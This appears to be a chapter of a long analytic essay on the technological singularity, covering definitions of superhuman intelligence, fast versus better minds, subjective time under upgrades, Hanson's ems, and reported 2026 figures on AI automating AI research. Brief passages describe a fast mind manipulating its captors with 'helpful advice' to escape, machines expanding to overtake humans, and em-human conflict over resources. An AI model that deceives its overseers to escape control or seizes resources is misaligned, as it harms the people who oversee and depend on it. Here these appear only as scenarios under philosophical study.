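Good's 1965 definition requires much more than superhuman intelligence, because an ultraintelligent machine must far surpass *all* the intellectual activities of *any* person. It has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels, which no human comes close to doing. A machine in the top 1 percent at every intellectual activity would be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived, but it would fail Good's test because many specialists in each field would still beat it.

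The philosopher David Chalmers divided the threshold into three stages in his 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

| Term | Range of tasks | Compared with | Margin |
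|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | All intellectual activities | Every human, however clever | Far above |
| Vinge's superhuman intelligence | Not stated | Humans in general | Any |
| Chalmers's AI | Intelligence overall | An average human | Equal or above |
| Chalmers's AI+ | Intelligence overall | The most intelligent human | Any |
| Chalmers's AI++ | Intelligence overall | The most intelligent human | As large as the gap between that human and a mouse |

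Chalmers used these stages to argue for an intelligence explosion. He expected AI within centuries and each further step within decades, barring a disaster, a deliberate ban or some other obstacle. The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people built the AI. If they can extend their method, for example by training a program with more data and faster chips, doing so should take them past the human level. Ordinary reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend it to produce children cleverer than anyone alive.

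The step from AI+ to AI++ repeats Good's argument about machines that design better machines. It works only if each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in design ability, and diminishing returns put that assumption in doubt.

### Faster minds and better minds

In 1993 Vinge used a prisoner to illustrate weak superhumanity, in which a mind is only faster than ours. He argued that if you were confined to your house, with only limited data links to captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" over years of your own time that would happen to set you free. He guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at that speed three weeks is more than 57,000 subjective years.

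Vinge admitted that he couldn't say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, so he used a thought experiment. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. A millionfold speed-up would fit those years into less than nine hours, but nobody would expect human insight to result. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

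More took up the example in 1998, saying that a very fast dog still couldn't play chess or solve differential equations. He accepted that weak superhumanity would probably follow easily from human-level AI, since engineers could speed the AI up, but he saw no reason for strong superhumanity to follow automatically. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to raise people to a higher level. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because programmers routinely copy software, edit it and test the new version overnight, which nobody can do with a brain. A fast human-level program might therefore rewire itself, as Vinge imagined rewiring the dog's mind. But it would still need to know what to change, and More was right that speed alone does not supply better ideas about intelligence.

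Whether weak superhumanity crosses the threshold depends on how much time each side gets. A sped-up copy of a person easily beats the original if each gets an hour, but the advantage disappears if the original gets as many years as the copy experiences. In a post that Finney and colleagues reprint, Vinge wrote that uploads with faster clocks "would not become much greater within themselves", although to the outside world a form of superhumanity would exist. So even an event in an agent can look different from inside and outside, unless the comparison specifies whose clock to use.

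### More's Surge and Vinge's simulations

Even if a strongly superhuman mind appeared, More expected only what he called a Surge, in which progress would accelerate impressively but come nowhere near vertical. A superintelligence would depend on experiments, money and other people's cooperation, so it would have to wait for results and work mostly at the pace of the organisations around it. More compared this with business computers. Companies had used them for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. He thought the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else, and that one or two would make little difference next to billions of people with improving tools.

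Vinge answered More by pointing him to an argument he had already given Bostrom, which Hal Finney quotes in a post in the collection from Finney and colleagues. People are building devices that run simulations faster than brains can, and Vinge thought it plausible that the resulting speed-up would look vertical compared with the human phase. The reasoning comes from his 1993 paper. Animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection does. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would bring another jump of the same kind. Vinge didn't welcome this, and told More that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer".

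Finney defended the argument on the mailing list. He added that simulations could be larger and more detailed than anything a brain can hold, like Deep Blue's search through billions of chess positions. Hanson objected that processors had become far faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might still have done too little of the world's thinking to matter. Hanson answered that even if total computing power did set the pace, it would double only every two years or so. He also pointed out that people have always had many more ideas than they could put into practice.

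Simulation can replace only some of the waiting that More described. Deep Blue could explore so many positions because its programmers knew all the rules of chess. Nobody fully understands how the human liver works, so a simulated drug trial would leave out whatever its designers didn't know, and those gaps are often the reason for running a trial. Vinge's reply is more convincing for fields in which the theory is reliable or the experiments are themselves computations. AI research is one of these fields, although its experiments need a lot of chips.

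Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much the remaining delays matter. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose that thinking takes 80 percent of the time in a research project and experiments take the other 20 percent. A mind that thinks a million times faster will finish the project only five times sooner. If simulation also cut the experiments to a tenth of their length, the project would finish fifty times sooner. More and Vinge disagree mainly about the size of the part that stays slow.

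Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has already run into a mild version of this problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by the time of the company's August risk report, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, but the company did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

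More would have expected this result, but it is only weak evidence for his view, because Claude has not been shown to be superhuman at research and the bottleneck may not last. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic now uses an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed code changes.

### Is the threshold sharp?

Intelligence is a collection of different abilities rather than a single quantity like height, so the threshold has no single date. Pocket calculators are far better than any human at arithmetic, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet neither could read a newspaper. If being superhuman at one mental task is enough, machines crossed the threshold decades ago.

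Good's machine must surpass people at every intellectual activity, so it arrives only when AI surpasses them at the last one. Counting more activities as intellectual can delay that date but never bring it forward. Two people who use Good's definition could therefore disagree by decades about the date because only one of them counts telling good jokes as an intellectual activity.

An overall score avoids this problem, but the result depends on how each ability is weighted. Suppose a machine scores 150 at mathematics and 70 at managing people, while the best humans score 100 at each. With equal weights, the machine averages 110 and is superhuman. If management counts twice as much as mathematics, the machine averages about 97, which is below the best humans.

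The threshold also depends on which humans the machine is compared with, and on what tools those humans have. A machine could outperform the median person at contract law long before it outperformed the best lawyer, and it might take longer still to match a law firm. Vinge claimed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test in existence, so the two together would already have been superhuman compared with a person with only a pencil.

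Chalmers recognised that intelligence might not be a single thing, but argued that his case for a singularity doesn't depend on it being one. His argument requires an ability that helps an agent create other agents with more of that ability, and some correlation between that ability and the others we care about. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. Defining the threshold by this skill ties it to a definite range of tasks and explains why crossing it would matter.

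Measuring how much AI helps people avoids having to rank it against them. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines levels by how many times faster AI makes the labour that goes into AI research and development. The speed-up is measured after people have had a reasonable time, such as six months, to integrate the system into their work. An AI that was worse than every researcher at choosing problems could still score fairly high on this scale if it did most other things quickly.

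### Sullivan's superhuman firms

Damien Sullivan argued in "Singularity: been there, done that", one of the posts that Finney and colleagues reprint, that superhuman agents already exist and that many of us work for them. Companies make things like the Boeing 747 and Microsoft Excel, which reportedly no one person fully understands. Language, writing, money and reliable contracts let people combine into organisations to carry out projects that no individual could grasp. These organisations can also break up and recombine. A huge one formed to reach the Moon and dissolved once it proved unsupportable. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but bases decisions on far more prior processing than one person could do.

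Sullivan expected direct links between brains to be revolutionary for individuals, and perhaps to dissolve them. But he thought the larger process would be a more efficient version of the one the West already had, and that an economist might observe only "a modest increase in GNP."

Vinge could not easily reject this, because his 1993 list of routes to superhuman intelligence included large computer networks together with their users. In his reply to Hanson, he imagined a superhuman whose self-aware part was no deeper than a person but coordinated a vastly more capable organisation beneath it, much like Sullivan's chief executive. He also gave some credence to "Metaman", the scenario in which humanity and its machines grow into a single superorganism. He recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference thought this had already happened centuries ago.

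If firms count as agents, superhuman intelligence already exists, so the definition does not identify a future event. Restricting "agent" to single minds would avoid this problem, but the restriction is hard to apply to modern AI systems. These often consist of many copies of a program passing work to one another, which makes them resemble a company at least as much as a person.

Good's requirement that the machine surpass humans in *all* intellectual activities is a better defence. Companies are superhuman at building airliners, but large groups do not outperform the best individual at everything. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won an internet game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. Organisations also think slowly, and nobody can copy one overnight or run it at twice the speed.

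Sullivan's argument therefore succeeds against a loose standard of superhuman intelligence but not against Good's. It also shows why comparing a machine with individuals can mislead. A machine that designed aircraft better than any single engineer would not yet match Boeing, as it would have to do to replace the company.

### What AI systems had reached by October 2026

AI testers now face the practical question of where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out, without instructions, how unfamiliar, game-like environments function. Humans can solve every environment, while the best AI model scored about 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. In September the test's organisers, the ARC Prize Foundation, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives two scores from the same day for OpenAI's flagship model, 62.7 percent and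 99.9 percent.

The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, produced the lower score. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the information in the model's context.

The lower score is better for comparing models, while the higher one shows what Astra can do with suitable support. Whether an AI has reached the human level on this test depends on whether the harness counts as part of the agent. There is a case for counting it, since nobody treats a mathematician with a notebook as a different agent from the mathematician. But a harness can also bring some of its designers' intelligence into the test, which is a reason to leave it out. Either way, a test that humans can already solve completely is poorly suited to showing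 that a machine has surpassed them. The foundation did not claim that Astra had artificial general intelligence.

In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it now had an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can complete "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition describes a capability threshold, since it gives a range of tasks and a human comparison. But "well-defined" excludes the work of finding a good problem, and the definition sets no success rate and no limit on how much help the human may give.

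Over the preceding six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. For example, an agent that runs all night and fails still adds to the total.

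Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic uses to measure the share of its research in which AI takes the lead. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but it had not reached AL5 in any area the company measured.

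Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures Claude's share of the work, not its speed or ability. Anthropic's staff might give Claude a task because it is cheaper than a person and good enough, or keep a task because they don't yet trust Claude with it. Even if Claude led all of the work, it would not necessarily be better than the people supervising it. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

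The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months is still striking, and it fits one of the signs of an approaching singularity that Vinge listed in 1998. He expected that the most effective research organisations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. More thought two factors would determine the speed of change, and one of them, numbers, is therefore no longer scarce.

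Superiority over human researchers is much patchier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems managed this about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. But according to HotHardware, Anthropic also reports large gaps in what it calls research taste, the ability to judge which problems are worth solving.

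Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Public benchmarks may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital.

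None of these measurements puts any system at AI+, let alone at Good's ultraintelligent machine. Going by the evidence the companies have published, no AI is yet better than the best humans at designing AI, which is the narrower threshold that Chalmers's argument requires. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but describes it as a system that can work under human supervision, so it could meet that target without building anything more intelligent than the supervisors.

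## Does the singularity disappear for those who are upgraded?

Under some definitions, the singularity can disappear for people who are upgraded. If a person's understanding grows as fast as technology does, the point beyond which they can't predict stays in their future. Even a finite-time singularity can become ordinary exponential growth when measured by the internal clock of a mind that speeds up enough relative to progress. Upgrading does not undo the crossing of a capability threshold or change who ends up with the land, energy and machines.

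### A horizon that moves with the observer

In a 1998 comment, Alexander Chislenko observed that every prediction is made by someone who chooses certain quantities and estimates their future values. Calling the future "unpredictable" is therefore incomplete, because someone who tracks other quantities might predict it quite well. Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it refers to an observer, allows for many possible points of entry, and suggests a place that nobody ever quite reaches.

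He thought that for most people the singularity had already arrived. Nobody had a good model of how technology and society shape each other, and most people had never tried to build one. A future full of smarter people and machines would confuse them about as much as the present did. Research organisations might meanwhile develop increasingly accurate models, so the world could become more predictable to them even as it became less predictable to individuals.

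In a mailing-list post that Finney and colleagues reprint, Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity "is ALWAYS in the future" and "will NEVER be reached." He described it as the horizon of a person's vision of the future. Faster progress packs more change into each year, which should bring the horizon closer. But people who approach it also become more intelligent, so they can imagine more of what lies ahead. Lorrey thought that these two effects would offset each other, and that people at every stage would consider themselves human and place the superhuman in the future.

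As evidence, Lorrey claimed that internet culture was already superhumanly incomprehensible to some people alive in 1998. Broderick replied sarcastically that this was undoubtedly why outsiders used worshipful terms like "geek" and "nerd". The example is weak. A hunter-gatherer may find the internet baffling, but Lorrey would have been just as lost on a hunt, and a hunter-gatherer's child can learn to use a computer without any upgrade. The example shows that foresight depends on what people have learned, but not that greater intelligence would extend foresight fast enough to keep the horizon away.

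Damien Sullivan, commenting on Vinge, suspected that the singularity was largely a matter of perspective, since progress bewilders anyone who imagines watching it without changing themselves. His extreme example is a chimpanzee that stays a chimpanzee while Cro-Magnon people, who are physically much weaker, drive its kind to extinction. But he found it implausible that the people who cause progress, or who follow it eagerly, would lose track of events, because they keep learning and revising their ideas. He thought the rest of humanity could keep up too, though possibly only with much better schooling.

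People can keep up by learning only if they have enough time. An engineer who reads everything about the new machines could keep up with a transition that takes thirty years, but not with one that takes a weekend. Sullivan himself did not rule out a "practical singularity", in which beings that think a thousand times faster than people overwhelm everyone.

In another of the posts from Finney and colleagues, dated 19 September 1998, Vinge agreed that "horizon" would be the better word for anyone raised above the human level, and added that such people might cope easily with the change. He kept the word "singularity" partly because he doubted that anyone could change so much and remain the same person.

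Changing a familiar thing beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even if every change is an improvement. Chislenko called this "death forward", and he answered that doubt by proposing that people think of themselves as processes rather than fixed things. Anyone who rejects this answer could say that upgraded people do not escape the singularity, because other people replace them before it arrives.

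### Kelly's mirage

The technology writer Kevin Kelly reached a conclusion like Lorrey's in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay from his online book The Technium. He gave two reasons, one about graphs and one about perception.

An exponential curve drawn on ordinary axes looks flat for most of its length and nearly vertical at the right-hand edge. If you extend the graph by ten years and rescale it, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and the curve looks nearly vertical at the new edge. Because the steep part is always wherever the graph ends, Kelly called the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us".

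Kelly's argument is correct for exponential growth, because every stretch of an exponential curve has the same shape. It fails for hyperbolic growth, because the curve 1/(1 − t) goes to infinity at t = 1 however anyone scales the graph. The argument therefore refutes people who read a date for the singularity off an exponential chart, but it does not rule out finite-time singularities.

Kelly also discussed a chart from Kurzweil's book in which the gaps between major events, from the origin of life onwards, shrink along a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line to the present, which seemed to put the singularity at that moment. Kelly thought that someone drawing the same chart in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called the extension "utterly invalid". The chart measures time backwards from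 the present on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step divides the remaining time by ten and the scale never reaches today. Kurzweil was right about the extension, but the same scale also prevents the chart from giving a date for the singularity.

Kurzweil agreed that the singularity is not a discrete event, but he argued that smooth growth still has important points. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic scale, but the second changed the world far more.

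No point on an exponential curve is special in itself, but a point can matter relative to something else, such as the number of people who might use a network or the limit of a person's abilities. Technology at some date exceeds what an unmodified human can follow, but no such date exists for a person whose abilities grow in step with the technology.

Kelly argued that people can recognise a new level of organisation only after they have reached it. He imagined a caveman by a fire trying to convince the others that they have started talking, while they have no idea what he means. Kelly expected life over the next hundred years to feel ordinary in the same way, until people slowly recognised that they had new tools for perceiving what had happened.

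But language presumably developed over many generations, so nobody lived long enough to compare the beginning with the end. The example therefore does not show that people would overlook a comparable change that took five years. Whether a transition feels gradual depends on how long it lasts relative to the observer's life, and an upgrade can change how much an observer experiences in a calendar year.

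### The comparison with a black hole

In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil said that the metaphor behind "singularity" was not a point of infinity but the event horizon around a black hole. These are different parts of the same object. The event horizon is the surface from inside which nothing can return, not even light. The singularity lies at the centre, where according to general relativity the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. For a black hole that does not spin and has no charge, the horizon's radius is

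r_s = 2GM/c²

where M is the hole's mass, G the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. For a hole with the mass of the sun, this is about 3 kilometres.

In coordinates that suit a falling observer, nothing becomes infinite at the horizon of such a hole. The usual equations contain a term that does, 1/(1 − r_s/r), where r measures distance from the centre and r_s is the radius of the horizon. This term makes the horizon look like a singularity too, because the equations use the time on a distant observer's clock, which is a poor choice for describing someone who falls in.

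No change of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre. One measure of curvature, 12r_s²/r⁶, has the same value in every coordinate system. It is finite at the horizon and grows without limit as r approaches zero.

An astronaut who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon. If the hole had four million times the mass of the sun, like the one at the centre of our galaxy, the astronaut would reach its centre within about a minute of crossing the horizon. A distant observer would see the astronaut slow down, redden and fade near the horizon, but would never see the astronaut cross it.

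A short blog post, *The event horizon is near*, applies this comparison to Kurzweil's singularity. To a fixed observer outside, a horizon looks like a singularity, while to someone falling in it always seems to be further down. The post adds that a black hole's gravity would tear the traveller apart, and hopes that the technological version will be kinder. (Near a small hole this would happen before the astronaut reached the horizon. Near a very large one it would happen only inside.)

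The comparison to a black hole's horizon fits Kelly's view better than Lorrey's. Lorrey had in mind a sailor's horizon, which retreats as the ship advances, so nobody ever reaches it. An astronaut crosses a black hole's horizon at a definite moment on the astronaut's own watch, but cannot tell when. Kelly's cavemen are like the astronaut because they have acquired language without noticing.

*Singularity: Nothing Unusual Except For Global Suicide*, a post on Science 2.0, makes the corresponding distinction for technology. In an "infinite singularity", something well defined and observable, such as computing speed, becomes infinite. A "horizon singularity" is a point of no return beyond which the future becomes unusually hard to predict. Infinities that come only from redefining the variables do not count. This suggests testing any claimed finite-time singularity by describing the same growth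 with a different clock and checking whether it still becomes infinite.

### The same growth on two clocks

Suppose the level of technology, W, starts at 1 when calendar time t is 0 and follows the hyperbolic law dW/dt = W². Then W = 1/(1 − t), which grows without bound as t approaches 1.

Now suppose that an upgraded agent's mind runs W times as fast as it did at the start. During a short calendar interval dt, it lives through W dt of subjective time. Adding up these intervals gives its total subjective time, s:

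s = −ln(1 − t)

This means that 1 − t = e^(−s), and since W = 1/(1 − t),

W = e^s

By the agent's own clock, technology grows exponentially and never reaches infinity.

| Calendar time | Level of technology | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6.9 |

The agent has an endless subjective future within the last tenth of the calendar, so it never experiences t = 1. An unmodified human can count down to that moment on a calendar.

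The AI theorist Marcus Hutter points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that the two observers disagree here as they do at a black hole, but with their roles reversed. The astronaut reaches the centre of the black hole in a finite time by their own watch, while a distant observer waits forever to see them cross the horizon. In a speed explosion, the participants have an infinite future, which fits into a finite time for everyone outside.

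Yudkowsky's doubling series gives a similar result in more familiar units. Each doubling of speed takes the machines two years of their own time, so after n doublings 2n subjective years have passed, but only 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) calendar years. After ten doublings, the machines have lived through 20 years and a human has lived through 3.996. The series ends about 34 hours later in calendar time, but the next doubling is still two subjective years away for the machines, so Moore's Law has not sped up from their perspective.

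Physics would stop the series at some point, but the two accounts would still differ. Suppose the machines reach their limit after twenty doublings, when they run about a million times as fast as they did at the start. This takes 40 years by their own clocks, but on the calendar they reach the limit two minutes before the four years are up. A human would describe a four-year explosion, while the machines would describe four decades of steady progress followed by stagnation.

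### When a faster clock is not enough

Measuring time by the agent's own thinking removed the infinity because progress and the agent's mind sped up by the same factor. Under dW/dt = W², the percentage growth rate and the agent's thinking speed are both proportional to W, so each 1% gain takes the same amount of thinking.

Suppose instead that the number of researchers grows in proportion to W as well as their speed, and that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to W², which gives dW/dt = W³. On the calendar, W = 1/√(1 − 2t), so technology becomes infinite at t = ½. To switch to the agent's clock, divide the growth rate by the speed of its mind:

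dW/ds = W³/W = W²

In subjective time, W again follows the hyperbolic law, W = 1/(1 − s), which goes to infinity at s = 1. Both the agent and an unmodified human face a singularity, but the agent gets twice as much time before it.

In general, if dW/dt = W^p and the mind's clock runs at speed W^q, then dW/ds = W^(p − q), where s is time on that clock. The mind reaches a singularity in finite time on its own clock if and only if p − q is greater than 1.

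| Growth on the calendar | Speed of the mind | Result on the calendar | Result in subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| dW/dt = W | W | Exponential growth | Linear growth |
| dW/dt = W² | 1 (unmodified) | Infinite at 1 | Infinite at 1 |
| dW/dt = W² | √W | Infinite at 1 | Infinite at 2 |
| dW/dt = W² | W | Infinite at 1 | Exponential growth |
| dW/dt = W³ | W | Infinite at ½ | Infinite at 1 |

An upgrade that lags behind, like the one in the third row, postpones the singularity without removing it. A person with brain implants might lag in this way. Hutter argues that a biological brain has limited capacity even with a direct link to a computer, so only the artificial part of an augmented person could keep accelerating. That part would come to dominate until the brain was superfluous, which he calls "a gradual way of getting sucked into the inside world". If he is right, people could not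 keep up indefinitely and remain biological.

The first row shows the opposite effect. If a mind speeds up enough, progress that looks exponential to a human looks linear to the mind, with a percentage growth rate that falls towards zero.

Speeding up a mind also does not by itself improve its understanding. Suppose a mind can make sense of technology up to 100 times its own level, and technology follows the hyperbolic law. An unmodified human at level 1 reaches this prediction horizon at t = 0.99. A mind that only speeds up reaches the same horizon after 4.6 units of subjective time, and can't make sense of technology beyond it either. But if the mind's level of understanding rises in step with technology, the horizon is always 4.6 subjective units ahead. Lorrey's moving horizon therefore requires minds that get better as well as faster, a condition he did not argue for, so weak superhumanity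 would not be enough.

Upgraded people also have to stay close to the leaders. On the smooth curve for the doubling series, a mind's speed after t years is 4/(4 − t). Suppose one group gets every improvement a month late. A month before the singularity, the leaders think 48 times as fast as an ordinary human and the latecomers 24 times as fast. A day before it, the leaders think 1,461 times as fast and the latecomers about 46 times. The latecomers are upgraded too, but from their point of view the leaders have disappeared into a singularity. With exponential growth, the ratio between the two groups' speeds would have stayed constant.

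How far people would spread out therefore depends on whether technology advances faster than it spreads. Sandberg's 1998 comment described forces in both directions. Early users of a useful technology are more likely to get the next one first. But newer technologies seemed to be spreading faster than older ones, and in Sweden, where people had nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, a sizeable share of the population owned one within about a decade.

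### Hutter's insiders and outsiders

Hutter imagines a society of software minds, perhaps scanned from human brains, that lives in a virtual world on increasingly powerful computers. He calls its members insiders and unmodified humans outsiders. What insiders experience depends on how they use the extra computing power.

If extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their virtual surroundings equally, the insiders cannot detect the change. If they can observe the physical world, they see it slow down and, in the mathematical limit, stop. Outsiders would seem slower to them, but not more stupid. If the extra power instead creates more insiders who think at the old speed, each individual still notices no change in themselves. The larger society would produce more inventions per calendar year, and it might be more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an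 ant. Hutter doubts that this collective intelligence grows without limit as a society adds members.

He also considers speeding up a mind without speeding up its surroundings. The mind then has longer to think about each observation but gets fewer observations per subjective hour, so its decisions are better reasoned and less well informed.

Any upgraded agent that works in the physical world would be in this last situation. A biologist who thinks a thousand times faster than a human would experience the overnight growth of a bacterial culture as a 500-day wait. The astronaut at the horizon notices nothing because the watch, the spacecraft and the astronaut's body all follow the same time. The laboratory does not speed up with the biologist, so an upgraded agent could easily tell that something had happened, even if its own thoughts felt normal.

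What outsiders see depends on where the computing power comes from. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, computers made from a fixed amount of matter become ever more efficient. At first, outsiders can record events and replay them in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Eventually their instruments are too slow, and they can measure only coarse physical properties such as heat. Hutter doubts they would still associate these measurements with intelligence. He adds that efficient societies compress their information, and that perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise.

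An outward explosion threatens outsiders, whereas an inward one may be interesting for them to watch. In an outward explosion, the computers' efficiency stays the same, but they consume more and more matter, so outsiders have to compete for resources with minds that outclass them. Outsiders can probably only flee, and the computers might eventually expand at close to the speed of light and overtake them.

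Hutter concludes that insiders would experience progress at a normal pace and that outsiders would soon be unable to recognise growing intelligence. He asks in what sense an intelligence explosion would then have happened, and compares it to a tree falling in a forest with nobody there to hear it.

Insiders could partly resolve the puzzle without relying on how progress felt. They could keep a copy of an earlier mind, run it at the same speed as a current one and give both the same problems. If the society had only sped up, the two would do equally well, whereas a more intelligent current mind would solve problems that the earlier one could not.

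Such a test would show an improvement but not its size, which depends on the scale. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence at time t is t, with perfect play at 1. On this scale, the program improves steadily until it is perfect. On the scale 1/(1 − t), its score goes to infinity at t = 1, though its moves are the same. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible.

### A short era for humans and a long one for ems

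*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a future in which most minds run a thousand times faster than human ones. An em is a computer emulation that copies the signalling patterns of a particular human brain closely enough to have the same habits and style of thought. Hanson assumes that ems can be copied and run at different speeds, but that nobody understands brains well enough to make more than a few small adjustments to their design, so his book is about weak superhumanity.

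Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two on the calendar. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that typical ems may experience this as millennia. Humans quickly lose their jobs, but he explains in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that they are collectively rich and get richer fast. Ems crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. Human lives do not change greatly, but a retired human who took a two-week holiday would miss about 38 years of em history.

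Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every few weeks to a month, compared with about fifteen years for the world economy in the industrial era. Humans would see growth far faster than any in history. But if the economy doubled every month, a typical em would live through 83 subjective years between doublings, so ems would experience growth more than five times slower than ours.

This happens because, in Hanson's account, most of the increase in the growth rate comes from factories that can produce workers as quickly as other equipment, and little comes from fast minds. Minds therefore speed up more than the economy does. Ems that run slower than the typical thousandfold rate find that jobs change before they can finish a career.

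Some ems would have the opposite experience. After perhaps a subjective century of work, an em has to retire to a slower speed, which costs much less. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports a middle estimate from Hanson that the slowest ems would run at a tenth of a billionth of human speed. At that rate, a thousand calendar years would pass in about three subjective seconds. An em this slow would skip the whole era and meet a far more abrupt singularity than any unmodified human, so becoming software does not in itself smooth the transition.

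Hanson's claim that subjective growth would be slow also depends on his view of research. In another Overcoming Bias post, he describes an argument he disagrees with, about research on AI that is not based on copying brains. The argument is that a million ems, each 100 times as good as an average researcher and a million times as fast as a human, might replace a thousand average researchers. If progress were proportional to total research effort, it would be a hundred billion times faster.

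Only part of that increase would vanish on the ems' own clocks. The factor of a million from their speed cancels out, but there are also 1,000 times as many of them, each 100 times as good, so they would still see progress speed up 100,000 times. Hanson thinks returns to additional researchers diminish, which would make the increase much smaller. If he is wrong, the ems could face an explosion of their own, as in the last row of the table above.

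Even in Hanson's version, ems have a prediction horizon. When the MIT interviewers asked him what comes after the em era, he said, "I know not what". A human who became an em to avoid the singularity might get a thousand years or more of understandable life, but would then reach the same unknown event as everyone else.

### What every observer would agree on

A faster clock changes the length of the interval between two events but not their order. If one machine passes a test before another on the calendar, it also passes first in the subjective time of any mind that follows both events. Observers would also agree on counts, such as the number of doublings so far or the number of people alive, but would disagree about rates, such as doublings per year.

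A singularity defined as a capability threshold does not disappear, however many upgrades a person has. Someone who gradually merged with machines might never notice a sudden change, and might come to think of unmodified humans as merely slow. But test records could still show when that person first outperformed all of them.

Control of resources does not depend on the observer either. Every mind needs hardware that takes up space and uses energy, and who owns a power station does not depend on whose clock measures time. Sullivan's chimpanzee lost its territory even though it understood nothing about the people who replaced it. Benford argued in 1998 that people who went through a singularity would still have to deal with everyone else whenever they wanted physical power. That gives unmodified humans some leverage as long as they own or can disrupt things that faster minds need, but they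 would lose this leverage in Hutter's outward explosion.

Faster minds have an advantage in such a contest. A typical em would have nearly three subjective years to plan its response to something a human did yesterday. A critic of Hanson's scenario argues on the economics site Econlib (2016) that even a small risk of conflict in each em generation would add up to a very large one over a human generation. Ems would also develop separate identities and social networks within a few of their own generations, which would raise the risk over time.

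If the chance of a war with humans is a constant 1 percent in each em generation of 25 subjective years, an em would expect such a war about once in 2,500 subjective years. But at a thousand times human speed, 80 em generations pass in two calendar years, so the chance of at least one war in that time is about 55 percent. An em could therefore reasonably consider its civilisation peaceful even though a human living next to it could reasonably be terrified.

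## Can unmodified humans predict or understand what comes after?

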